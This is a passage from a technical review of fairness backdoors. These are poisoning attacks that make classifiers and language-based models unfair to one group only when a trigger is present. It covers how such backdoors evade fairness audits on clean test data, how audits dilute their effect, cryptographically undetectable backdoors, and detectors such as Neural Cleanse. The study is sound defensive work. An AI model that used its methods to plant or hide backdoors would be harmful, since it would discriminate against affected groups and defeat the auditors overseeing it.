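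The gap later fell for all three attacks, as accuracy rose to about 95% or more for both women and men, leaving little room for a difference. A user who audits the model only after adapting it to skin images would therefore miss the earlier warning sign. Elsewhere, the gap often stayed large. On HAM10000 after two rounds, it was still 9.57 to 10.87 points for DeepSeek and 5.81 to 7.31 for Qwen. On CheXpert, LLaVA's clean gap rose from 5.36 points at release to 11.28 after one round of O-LoRA, then fell to 4.54.

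Even the figures for LLaVA on HAM10000 are uncertain. A second table in the paper lists the same gaps on triggered images but different gaps on clean ones, 7.69 points at release and 1.91 after two rounds of LoRA. It also gives an overall accuracy of 54.23% on triggered images after one round, which is impossible if the model was right about 60.62% of women and 90.67% of men.

A large fairness gap on clean inputs does not prove that poisoning caused it, since the skin classifier of Zheng and colleagues had one without being poisoned. Zheng and colleagues and Xue and colleagues both reported results for unpoisoned models, but Luo and Shu report none. Their three attacks have similar gaps at release, which could come from the images or from LLaVA itself, since all three use both. The gaps could also come from poisoning images of women, which all three attacks do. Without an unpoisoned LLaVA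 trained on the same images, it is impossible to tell whether PFBA makes a model less fair on clean inputs.

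## Three borderline cases: visible bias, uneven triggers and unpoisoned models

Three recent attacks involve demographic groups and triggers, or something like triggers, but don't fully meet the definition of a fairness backdoor. *FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) poisons a filter for abusive language, but the bias shows on ordinary posts. The trigger that *FIDA* plants in face-analysis models works about equally well on every racial group tested. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, make a content filter respond differently to black and white faces without poisoning it.

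| Attack | Accurate on clean inputs | No less fair on clean inputs | Unfair on triggered inputs | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | No | No | Not measured | Yes |
| FIDA | Mostly | Yes, in the one test by race | Not by design | Yes |
| Cerreta and Costa | Yes (model unchanged) | Yes (model unchanged) | Yes | No |

### FABLE: bias on ordinary posts

In FABLE, the attacker is a spy whom one social media company sends to work at a competitor. The spy inserts a trigger such as "bb" or "blk" into non-abusive training posts from the minority group and changes their labels to "abusive". The attack does not use anti-poisoning.

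Liang and colleagues tested this on 16,672 Jigsaw comments, with Black people as the minority group, and on 6,883 tweets labelled as sexist or not, with women as the minority group. Two classifiers were small networks that used text representations, one from BERT and the other from HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. A third classifier used adversarial debiasing, a training method that penalises predictions from which a second network can infer the group.

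The table shows results for FABLE and a re-run of Un-Fair Trojan, which labels triggered posts by group. Each cell gives the figures without an attack, with Un-Fair Trojan and with FABLE, in that order.

| Dataset and classifier | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, BERT | 73.6 / 73.8 / 65.2 | 1.49 / 1.33 / 2.02 |
| Jigsaw, HateBERT | 75.9 / 70.1 / 66.0 | 1.71 / 2.04 / 2.49 |
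| Jigsaw, debiased BERT | 72.7 / 71.8 / 64.9 | 1.06 / 0.30 / 10.25 |
| Tweets, BERT | 89.0 / 87.4 / 83.8 | 6.55 / 6.07 / 8.30 |
| Tweets, HateBERT | 89.6 / 87.6 / 83.9 | 7.32 / 10.98 / 12.74 |
| Tweets, debiased BERT | 87.3 / 85.7 / 75.2 | 10.75 / 11.95 / 19.22 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise that FABLE increased HateBERT's fairness gaps on Jigsaw by nearly 50%. In absolute terms, the demographic parity difference rose by 0.78 percentage points, from 0.0171 to 0.0249, while accuracy fell by 9.88 points, from 0.7589 to 0.6601. All three attacked Jigsaw classifiers were less accurate than a filter that never flagged anything, which would be right about 73% of the time because only 27.4% of the comments are abusive.

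Most of the damage to HateBERT had little to do with race. FABLE also reports F1, which combines the share of flagged comments that are abusive with the share of abusive comments that are flagged. If the test set has the same share of abusive comments as the whole dataset, accuracy and F1 together imply that the classifier flagged about 8% of harmless comments before the attack and 25% after it. The share of all comments it flagged rose by about 14 percentage points. Since the gap between groups barely changed, the extra flags must have fallen on both groups almost equally.

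The debiased classifier on Jigsaw is the clearest case of discrimination. Its demographic parity difference rose by more than 9 points, even though debiasing is meant to make a model fairer.

### Did the test posts contain the trigger?

FABLE's algorithm changes only the training data. The paper describes no triggered test set and reports no attack success rate. It contrasts FABLE with conventional backdoors, which should not harm test-set performance, and explains that FABLE's triggers "act as noise" that skews predictions for the target group.

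The figures also suggest that the test posts contained no trigger. After target-group poisoning without anti-poisoning, a working trigger makes the model assign nearly every input to the target class, as the experiments with TrojFair and BadFair showed. If every Jigsaw test comment had contained such a trigger, the model would have called nearly all of them abusive, and accuracy would have been about 27%. If only the comments about Black people had contained it, the demographic parity difference would have been very large. HateBERT's accuracy of 66% and difference of 2.49 points fit neither case.

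FABLE's results for RIPPLES, a conventional backdoor, are harder to explain. RIPPLES lowered HateBERT's clean accuracy on Jigsaw by 7.8 points, compared with only 0.6 points in the BadFair paper. Liang and colleagues describe RIPPLES as an attack that maximises classification error, so their version may differ from the original.

If the test posts were clean, FABLE is ordinary fairness poisoning with an unusual word in the poisoned examples. It fails the first two conditions, and nobody has measured the third. The trigger may not be necessary. In a separate test on Jigsaw, poisoning harmless comments about Black people produced a demographic parity difference of 11.22 points, while relabelling abusive comments about white people as harmless produced 9.06. Both changes make the label "abusive" more common among comments about Black people relative to those about white people. Liang and colleagues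 do not report a control with the same label changes but no trigger, which would show whether the inserted words contribute anything.

Those two figures come from older experiments. The first matches the debiased classifier's result in *Beyond Detection* (Liang, Payani and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, but not the 10.25 points in the new main table.

Liang and colleagues conclude that FABLE is "both imperceptible and difficult to detect". They did not test a detector, and an accuracy loss of 5 to 12 points is easy to notice. But their scenario does not require stealth, because the rival company wants users to see the filter fail and lose trust in it.

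### A failed attack or a hidden one?

The re-run of Un-Fair Trojan changed the demographic parity difference by −0.8 to +3.7 points, whereas Furth and colleagues had claimed an increase of up to 30%. Liang and colleagues treat the small changes as a sign that their own attack is stronger.

However, a successful fairness backdoor would also cause only a small change on clean test posts. With BERT on Jigsaw, the re-run left accuracy 0.2 points higher and the demographic parity difference 0.16 points lower than without an attack. The 2023 version by Liang and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 0.20 points for both fairness figures, so the 0.16-point drop could easily be due to chance. This classifier met the first two conditions. It may have contained a backdoor that nobody activated, or it may have learned nothing from the poisoned posts.

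Adding the trigger to the test posts would distinguish the two. A working backdoor would then push the demographic parity difference towards 100 points under Un-Fair Trojan's labelling rule. Without that test, FABLE's comparison ranks attacks by how much bias they show when the trigger is absent, so a perfectly hidden attack would come last.

In one re-run, Un-Fair Trojan lowered HateBERT's accuracy on Jigsaw by 5.8 points. A quality check could catch that drop, so the attack doesn't look like a hidden backdoor in this case.

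### FIDA: equal success, unequal exposure

FIDA attacks an encoder, a network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Other developers train classifiers on those numbers, for instance to estimate age or recognise emotions. The attacker fine-tunes the encoder so that any face with the trigger gets numbers similar to those of faces in the target class. The triggers are thicker eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard, which a program draws onto the photograph.

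In the main test by race, the downstream classifier sorted faces from the UTKFace dataset into five racial categories, and the target class was "White". Overall accuracy on clean photographs was 76.92% with the poisoned encoder and 76.29% with a clean one. Accuracy for individual races changed by between −0.87 and +2.21 percentage points. Poisoning reduced accuracy more in some other settings. For example, an emotion classifier scored 65.48% with a poisoned encoder and 71.47% with a clean one.

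The trigger worked about equally well on faces in the four other racial categories, with success rates from 99.08% to 99.74%, so by this measure FIDA is an ordinary backdoor.

The accuracy gap on triggered images would suggest the opposite. Labelling a white face "White" is correct, so a trigger that makes the classifier label everyone "White" leaves accuracy nearly perfect for white people and below 1% for everyone else. The accuracy gap would be close to 100 points, but the demographic parity difference would be close to zero because the classifier gives all groups the same label. Any ordinary backdoor has this effect when the target class is a demographic group. Age or emotion classification would be a better test for a group condition, but FIDA reports success by race only for race classification.

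A trigger that works equally well on everyone can still harm groups unequally, because some people naturally look as if they have it. For each group:

accidental activation rate = share of people who resemble the trigger × share of those people who activate it

As an invented example, suppose 40% of the men and 1% of the women in a dataset have beards, and half of all real beards activate a beard trigger. The backdoor would then activate by accident for 20% of the men and 0.5% of the women, even though no attacker had altered their photographs. FIDA does not measure how common beards are in each group or how often real beards activate the trigger, but it notes that such features vary with age, gender expression, culture and facial structure.

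With glasses as the trigger, accuracy on clean photographs was 75.49%, only 0.8 points below that of the clean encoder. Real glasses probably caused few extra errors, unless the poisoned encoder improved in other ways. Perhaps few people in the test set wore glasses, or real glasses did not look enough like the drawn ones to activate the trigger. Accuracy could also have dropped more in a small group than it did on average.

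Text triggers can misfire in the same way. Some triggers in FABLE are misspellings of a group's name, but others are real words, such as "blacks", "females" and "blank". People who know nothing about the attack also write these words, and the first two are especially likely to appear in posts about those groups.

Accidental resemblance to a trigger also complicates defence. A filter that rejected every face with a possible trigger would turn away people with real beards or glasses, which would create its own group disparity. FIDA recommends looking for abnormal model behaviour instead.

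### Making an unpoisoned filter sort people by race

Cerreta and Costa attacked Falcons.ai's image filter, which labels images "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work, for example because of sex or violence). They had no access to its training data or weights, and nobody is known to have poisoned it. Their program repeatedly varies a mask that alters colour, brightness, compression or geometry in parts of an image. It keeps the versions that best make the filter label images of one demographic group "normal" and images of another "nsfw".

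They used faces from UTKFace, with equal numbers from the two groups in each task, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Groups to separate | Accuracy in three runs | Accuracy when the three masks vote |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Up to 25 and over 25 | 65%, 64%, 64% | 68% |
| Men and women | 66%, 66%, 64% | 69% |

In the best run on race, the filter labelled 211 of 250 masked white faces (84.4%) "nsfw", but only 31 of 250 masked black faces (12.4%). If "normal" is the correct label for all these portraits, the accuracy gap is 72 percentage points. That is larger than any triggered gap in TrojFair's main results, although the tasks differ.

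The filter's behaviour therefore fits all three conditions. On unmasked images, it is as accurate and fair as before, because nobody changed it. With the mask, it fails mainly for white people. Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor attack, but they found the behaviour rather than planting it.

They attribute the result to biases that the filter had already learned. In all 12 of their runs on race, the masks led the filter to label white faces "nsfw", which they take as a hint that unsafe images in its training data may have shown mostly white people. But the formula they print for scoring masks rewards "normal" for one group and "nsfw" for the other. If they chose in advance which group got which label, the direction is not evidence about the training data. If the search could choose either direction, 12 identical outcomes would be very unlikely by chance.

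A filter that changes brightness and colour could move images of lighter-skinned people across the classifier's decision boundary while leaving those of darker-skinned people on the other side, so it may not need any stored representation of race. This would also explain why race was easier to separate than age or gender.

The new task can have little to do with the original one. In another experiment, Cerreta and Costa trained a network themselves to recognise handwritten digits, so they knew its training data was clean. With a suitable mask, its answers "4" and "8" distinguished the letters A and B with 96.45% accuracy, although it had never been trained on letters.

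### Why a gap needs a reference model

An unpoisoned model can also make more errors on some groups than on others, and finding such a gap doesn't require an elaborate search for a mask. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including artificial noise, to photographs. On one dataset, commercial systems were roughly 25% more likely to make errors on people with darker skin than on people with lighter skin. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) extended the tests to academic models and again found more errors for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine. An auditor who added noise to images and found a gap between groups might have found this pattern rather than a backdoor.

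A strong response to one pattern does not prove poisoning either. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models and found 315 patterns that worked like triggers. One image classifier assigned 93.82% of test images to a single class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture. Adding the word "tomatoes" could flip a film-review classifier's verdict on 90% of test samples.

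Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, found weaker natural triggers in a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They optimised patches against clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. Once they excluded patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, success rates were similar for both kinds of model. They judged these natural weaknesses less severe than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. However, many of their classifiers had been trained to resist small image changes, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of Tao and colleagues. A high success rate makes a planted backdoor more plausible, but no general threshold proves one.

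In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can separate planted triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in a training set and left the labels unchanged. The resulting classifier tended to label images containing a hat as cats. But tennis balls had a similar effect on a classifier trained on the unaltered photographs.

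A test for a planted fairness backdoor therefore needs an unpoisoned reference model, preferably with the same architecture and training method and with training data that the auditor trusts. The useful quantity is how much more the perturbation widens the gap in the suspect model than in the reference:

excess change = (G′ − G) in the suspect model − (G′ − G) in the reference model

G is the accuracy of the non-target group minus that of the target group on unaltered inputs, and G′ is the same difference on altered inputs. Unlike the clean and triggered gaps, G and G′ are signed, so the formula also accounts for a gap that changes direction. If noise widens the gap from 2 to 12 points in the suspect model and from 2 to 9 in the reference, only 3 points of the 10-point increase need another explanation. Those 3 points could come from random differences between training runs, so it is better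 to compare the suspect with several reference models.

When the auditor finds the perturbation by searching, they have to run the same search separately on the reference model. A mask optimised for one clean model will often work less well on another, and that difference would look like evidence of poisoning. In Cerreta and Costa's three runs on race, accuracy ranged from 73% to 86%, so the outcome can vary this much even within one model.

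FIDA uses a clean encoder as a control in a face-search experiment. The poisoned encoder returned at least one face from the attacker's target group among the top five results for 93.50% of triggered photographs. The clean encoder did so for 48.67%, so about 45 percentage points can be attributed to the poisoning.

FIDA also tested BARBIE, a detector that learns what normal encoders look like from known clean examples. When those examples were trained on different kinds of data from the encoders being tested, BARBIE flagged every poisoned encoder but also 53% to 57% of the clean ones.

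The main comparison in the BadFair paper gives no results for the unpoisoned model on triggered comments, so some of the effect of the optimised trigger words might appear in that model too.

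## Why a fairness audit on clean test data passes a backdoored model

When every test input is clean, a fairness audit measures only the clean gap, which a good fairness backdoor barely changes. Zheng et al. and Xue et al. both base their claims of stealth on this. Those claims hold for audits that use a clean test set, but some audits use other data. New York City's audit of hiring software, for example, normally uses records of the software's past decisions about real applicants. Those records can include triggered inputs, but the backdoor can still go unnoticed if the triggered inputs are too few to change an average.

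### The bias audit in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* bars employers from using software that largely decides which job applicants or candidates for promotion advance unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

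The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law and defines the calculations in a rule, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023):

selection rate = people in a category whom the tool selects / people in that category who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

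If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median score of all applicants. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the rule's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

Like demographic parity, the impact ratio does not depend on whether the decisions are correct. The audit also measures only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender (*Null Compliance*, 2024). It would not cover age, which defined the target group in TrojFair's ISIC experiment, or religion, which defined it in BadFair's main experiment.

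New York City's law on automated hiring tools sets no pass mark for the audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though discrimination law may still require action. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to expressly recognise claims over discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers can be liable for such effects when they use AI, unless they can justify the practice. An employer who unknowingly bought a backdoored tool might therefore be liable for the attacker's discrimination.

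### Which data the auditor sees

The rule requires historical data, meaning data from the tool's actual use. Several employers can pool their records, and an employer who has never used the tool can rely on other employers' data. An auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets no requirements for test data, although the published summary must include the source of the data. A new tool can therefore pass an audit on a clean test set, as the attack papers assume.

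Historical data can include triggered applications, but only if the attacker has already used the trigger. Because an audit is valid for a year, an attacker could wait until the audit is finished before using it. An employer may also limit the data to one region or period if the audit explains why, which could leave out the place or months of the attack. Applicants whose sex or race is unknown do not count towards the ratios, and auditors may not infer the missing information. The rule's example leaves out 250 people for this reason.

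### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Even the law's basic requirements have been weakly enforced. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

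The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. It describes a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash but mentions no penalty under Local Law 144.

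Stricter enforcement would not by itself expose a fairness backdoor, because the required calculations compare selection rates and do not include a search for hidden behaviour.

### What European law requires

Zheng and colleagues write that Recital 71 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the EU AI Act require fairness assessments before deep learning models are put to high-impact use. Xue and colleagues make a similar claim, and both papers overstate what the law requires.

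Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, organisations that profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects. The recital prescribes no test, and recitals explain an EU law without creating duties of their own. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, after TrojFair appeared in December 2023.

Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems trained on data to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Their technical documentation must also cover potentially discriminatory impacts. However, the Act sets no fairness metric or maximum gap between groups. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not comment moderation, which is BadFair's example.

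Article 15 is more relevant to backdoors because it requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect data poisoning. A provider who tested fairness thoroughly on clean data but ignored this requirement could miss the attack.

### Auditing TrojFair's face model on paper

TrojFair's ResNet-18 for FairFace had a clean gap of 0.99 percentage points and a triggered gap of 49.63, with women as the target group. Suppose that an auditor tests it on photographs of which a share p in each group contains the trigger. Each group's accuracy is then a weighted average of its accuracy on clean and on triggered photographs. If the model is less accurate for women in both cases, the auditor measures:

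measured gap = (1 − p) × clean gap + p × triggered gap

If the model is slightly more accurate for women on clean photographs, the two gaps partly cancel out:

measured gap = |p × triggered gap − (1 − p) × clean gap|

Zheng and colleagues do not report which group had the higher clean accuracy, so the table shows both cases. The last column gives roughly how many people each group would need for the change in the first case to equal the 95% margin of error, assuming the auditor already knew the exact clean gap.

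| Share with the trigger | Gap if women do worse on clean photos | Gap if women do better on clean photos | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| 0.1% | 1.04 | 0.94 | 6.6 million |
| 1% | 1.48 | 0.48 | 66,000 |
| 10% | 5.85 | 4.07 | 660 |

With 5,000 people per group, roughly as many as in FairFace's standard test set, the margin of error is about 1.8 points. If 0.1% of the photographs contain the trigger, they add 0.05 points to the gap, far too little to notice. If 10% contain it, they add almost five points, and the auditor would probably see that something was wrong.

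In the second case, a few triggered photographs make the model look fairer. The measured gap shrinks as p rises, reaches zero when about 2% of the photographs contain the trigger, and then grows.

The same dilution affects New York's impact ratio. Suppose a trigger cut the selection rate for women in the rule's example from 47% to 5% and left the rate for men at 48%. If 10% of the women's applications contained the trigger, about 50 women would lose their place in the next round, but the impact ratio would still be 0.89. By a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if more than a fifth of the women's applications contained the trigger.

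### Missing, diluted and unknown triggers

Dilution is only one of three reasons why an audit can fail. The simplest is that the test set contains no trigger at all. If the auditor draws n inputs at random from a large pool in which a share p contains the trigger, the chance of drawing no triggered input is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of inputs contain the trigger, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no inputs with the trigger, and a sample of 10,000 almost always contains at least one. If only one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. If the test set was collected before the attacker used the trigger, none of its inputs contain it, and a larger sample from the same source does not help.

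An audit can miss the backdoor even when its sample includes triggered inputs. If the trigger appears in p = 0.1% of photographs, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten with the trigger, too few to noticeably change the average. A larger sample can help, but dividing p by ten multiplies the number of photographs needed by a hundred.

An auditor who knew the trigger could avoid both problems by adding it to every test input. The measured gap would then be 49.63 points, and a few dozen photographs per group would reveal it. But the auditor does not know the trigger and usually cannot guess it. A square of 10 by 10 pixels, the size used in Un-Fair Trojan, has 256³⁰⁰ possible colour patterns, a number with more than 700 digits. BadFair's main trigger on Jigsaw had three tokens, and RoBERTa's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 125 trillion ordered combinations of that length.

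Very short text triggers are an exception, because a program could test all 50,000 tokens one by one. BadFair's trigger produced a gap of 21 points even when it was only one token long. An attacker who expected such a test would have to use a longer trigger.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Some backdoors escape detection even when the test inputs are chosen very cleverly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions.

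In the paper's example, a bank pays a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank checks the model's accuracy on data that Snoogle has not seen. But Snoogle keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change any application slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Snoogle then sells this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

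In the formal version, an honest training algorithm produces a model h, while the attacker's algorithm produces a model h̃ and a key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D that outputs 1 for "suspicious" and 0 otherwise, this difference is negligible:

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

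"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the attacker increases the security setting, such as the key length.

A fairness audit is a test of this kind because it feeds inputs to the model, computes a gap and compares it with a limit. The backdoored model can't fail the audit noticeably more often than the honest one, because the audit would then distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. This applies to any fairness metric that an auditor can compute efficiently, even if the auditor chooses each input based on the model's earlier outputs.

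Goldwasser and colleagues describe two kinds of backdoor. The first can be added to any model and is hidden from auditors who can query the model but not look inside it. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature and, if so, changes the model's answer. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

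The second kind of backdoor stays hidden even from auditors who can also read every weight and all the training data. It works on Random Fourier Features, a method that applies randomly chosen functions to the input and trains only the weights that combine them, and on a simple network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the real data but replaces the random starting numbers with specially chosen ones. To tell these from truly random numbers, an auditor would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, such as certain ones about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

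### Limits of the theorem

The theorem assumes an attacker who controls training, so it does not apply to TrojFair or BadFair, whose attackers only alter data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning not to meet their standard because statistical tests can find traces of it. PFBA's attacker does control training, but Luo and Shu did not use Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions and offer no comparable proof.

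The stronger guarantee also covers only two simple types of model, not a ResNet or a large language model. Both guarantees depend on cryptographic assumptions that are standard but unproven.

The backdoors in the theorem also don't depend on the applicant's group, since the key works on any application. Snoogle could still discriminate by selling its service to only one group, or by secretly altering another group's applications so that the model rejects them.

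Finally, the guarantee may not hold once an auditor has seen triggered inputs. A bank that kept its customers' applications would have some that Snoogle had altered, and could notice that the model approved people it would otherwise refuse. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with the signature method, even someone who can request altered versions of many inputs cannot work out how to alter another one, so copying a suspicious pattern onto test inputs would not activate this backdoor.

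### A later reply about poisoned data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that attackers who only poison data cannot get this kind of protection. Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs activate it. If the rule influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training algorithm has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same algorithm, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

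Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. Neither did better than chance when the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem.

TrojFair and BadFair seem to fit Kaneko's definition, because their rule ("the trigger is present and the input belongs to the target group") reaches the victim's model only through poisoned data. But the result is of little help to an auditor with a clean test set, because the defender in the proof can read the model's weights and already has a representative set of inputs labelled by whether they activate the backdoor. Kaneko's claim also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor.

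The result is consistent with the earlier theorem, because Goldwasser and colleagues plant their backdoors through the weights and the randomness of training. Kaneko notes that a key can stay hidden in the weights if the attacker writes it there directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

### Auditing live decisions

Since a clean test set has no trigger, an obvious remedy is to audit the decisions the model makes in use. New York already does this in part, but averaging the results can hide an attack. Breaking them down by place, time and source would make the audit more sensitive.

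Suppose 100 offices of equal size use TrojFair's face model, and an attacker adds the trigger to every photograph at one of them. Across all the offices, 1% of photographs contain the trigger, and the measured gap is at most 1.48 points. At the affected office, the gap is about 50 points. If that office had only 50 people per group, the margin of error would be about 18 points, so its gap would still stand out among 100 offices. New York's rule sets only minimum calculations, so an auditor could add a breakdown by office. However, this breakdown would not reveal an attack that spread the same number of triggered photographs evenly across all the offices.

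Live data often lack the correct answers needed to calculate accuracy. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Auditors can compare selection rates without these answers, but a difference could also reflect a difference in qualifications. A live audit also can find a backdoor only after it has harmed people.

### Auditing the whole input pipeline

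An auditor can also test the systems that inputs pass through before they reach the model. The auditor would submit each test case twice, once directly to the model and once through the same camera, upload form or archive as real cases, and compare the two outputs.

This works well against an intruder who adds the trigger to every image in a hospital's archive. The FairFace model would classify about 97% of the women's photographs that went through the compromised archive as "0 to 9 years". Since only about 14% of the people pictured are that young, 20 photographs of women would probably be enough to reveal a problem. The auditor would not need to know the correct ages, because a large difference between the two sets of answers is suspicious.

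The test detects only triggers that the pipeline adds to the auditor's own cases. It would miss natural triggers such as glasses, and BadFair's trigger, which the writer of a toxic comment adds. It would also miss an intruder who altered only chosen people's images, or who recognised the test cases and left them unaltered. Image compression or a poor camera can affect groups unequally without a backdoor, so comparison with an unpoisoned reference model is useful here too.

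### Adding candidate triggers to test inputs

If the auditor can guess what the trigger might be, they can add each candidate to the inputs in a clean test set and measure the gap again. Candidates could include triggers from published attacks, such as "cf" and "bb", and unusual words or marks that recur in live inputs, especially where people have complained about the decision.

The auditor must add each candidate trigger to inputs from every group. TrojFair's trigger changes far fewer predictions for men than for women, so an auditor who tested it only on photographs of men could mistake its effect for ordinary error.

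A negative result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the real trigger may not be on the list. Even a nearly correct guess can fail, since some image triggers lose much of their effect when their position or appearance changes. This method is therefore better for confirming a suspected backdoor than for ruling one out.

### Reducing the risk without finding the backdoor

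Because detection can be infeasible, Goldwasser and colleagues also consider ways to make a backdoor harmless. A supplier could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm with properly random numbers. Such a proof would block their second construction but not TrojFair, whose victims train the model honestly on poisoned data.

Another option is to add random noise to each input before it reaches the model, to disrupt small changes made with the key, but the user must know roughly how large those changes can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and enough noise to stop them might ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A few rounds of further training are also unreliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoors can survive them.

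### Real incidents

The papers on fairness backdoors describe experiments, and none documents an attack on real users of a deployed system. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because someone wrongly refused a job or loan would see an ordinary rejection. They would need data on many other applicants to discover that a hidden pattern affected only their group.

Complaints are an unreliable way to detect even simpler problems. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the New York Comptroller found that the city had received very few complaints about hiring tools and recommended that the department find out why. A person can report a missing notice or bias audit without technical evidence, but someone harmed by a fairness backdoor would probably not know there was anything to report.

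## Detectors that reconstruct the trigger

An auditor who does not know the trigger may be able to work it out from the trained model. In trigger inversion, the auditor uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that pushes some clean inputs into one class. If an unusually small pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

Detectors that reconstruct the trigger work well on many ordinary backdoors but have mostly failed on group-conditional ones. In the BadFair experiments, one detector for text models caught 6 of 50 backdoored models and another caught 9. Versions that search each group separately have produced results hard to tell from guessing.

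### How Neural Cleanse works

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed a backdoor detector for image classifiers. They reasoned that moving every image into the same class normally takes a large change, but with a backdoor the change can be as small as the trigger.

As in TrojFair, a candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask's value for each pixel, between 0 and 1, determines how far the pattern replaces the original image:

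altered pixel = (1 − m) × original pixel + m × Δ

The detector then works in three steps.

1. For one class y, it searches for the mask and pattern that minimise L(f(altered image), y) + λ|m| over the clean images. The loss L is low when the network f puts the altered images in class y, and |m|, the sum of the mask values, is low when the pattern is small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.
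2. It repeats the search for every other class, which gives one pattern size per class.
3. It checks whether any of these sizes is abnormally small.

The check uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

A class is suspicious if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. In an invented example, the patterns for a network's five classes have sizes 12, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the smallest pattern has an index of 88 / 14.8, or 5.9.

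Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks stayed below 2. The reconstructed patterns did not exactly match the triggers. For the digit network, the search reconstructed a 16-pixel trigger as a pattern of size 12, partly because it drops pixels that are not needed to activate the backdoor.

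The detector can miss large triggers. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14. The outlier test also cannot work on a model with only two classes, such as a filter for toxic comments, because the sizes of the two reconstructed triggers are equally far from their median. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67.

### Searching for words instead of pixels

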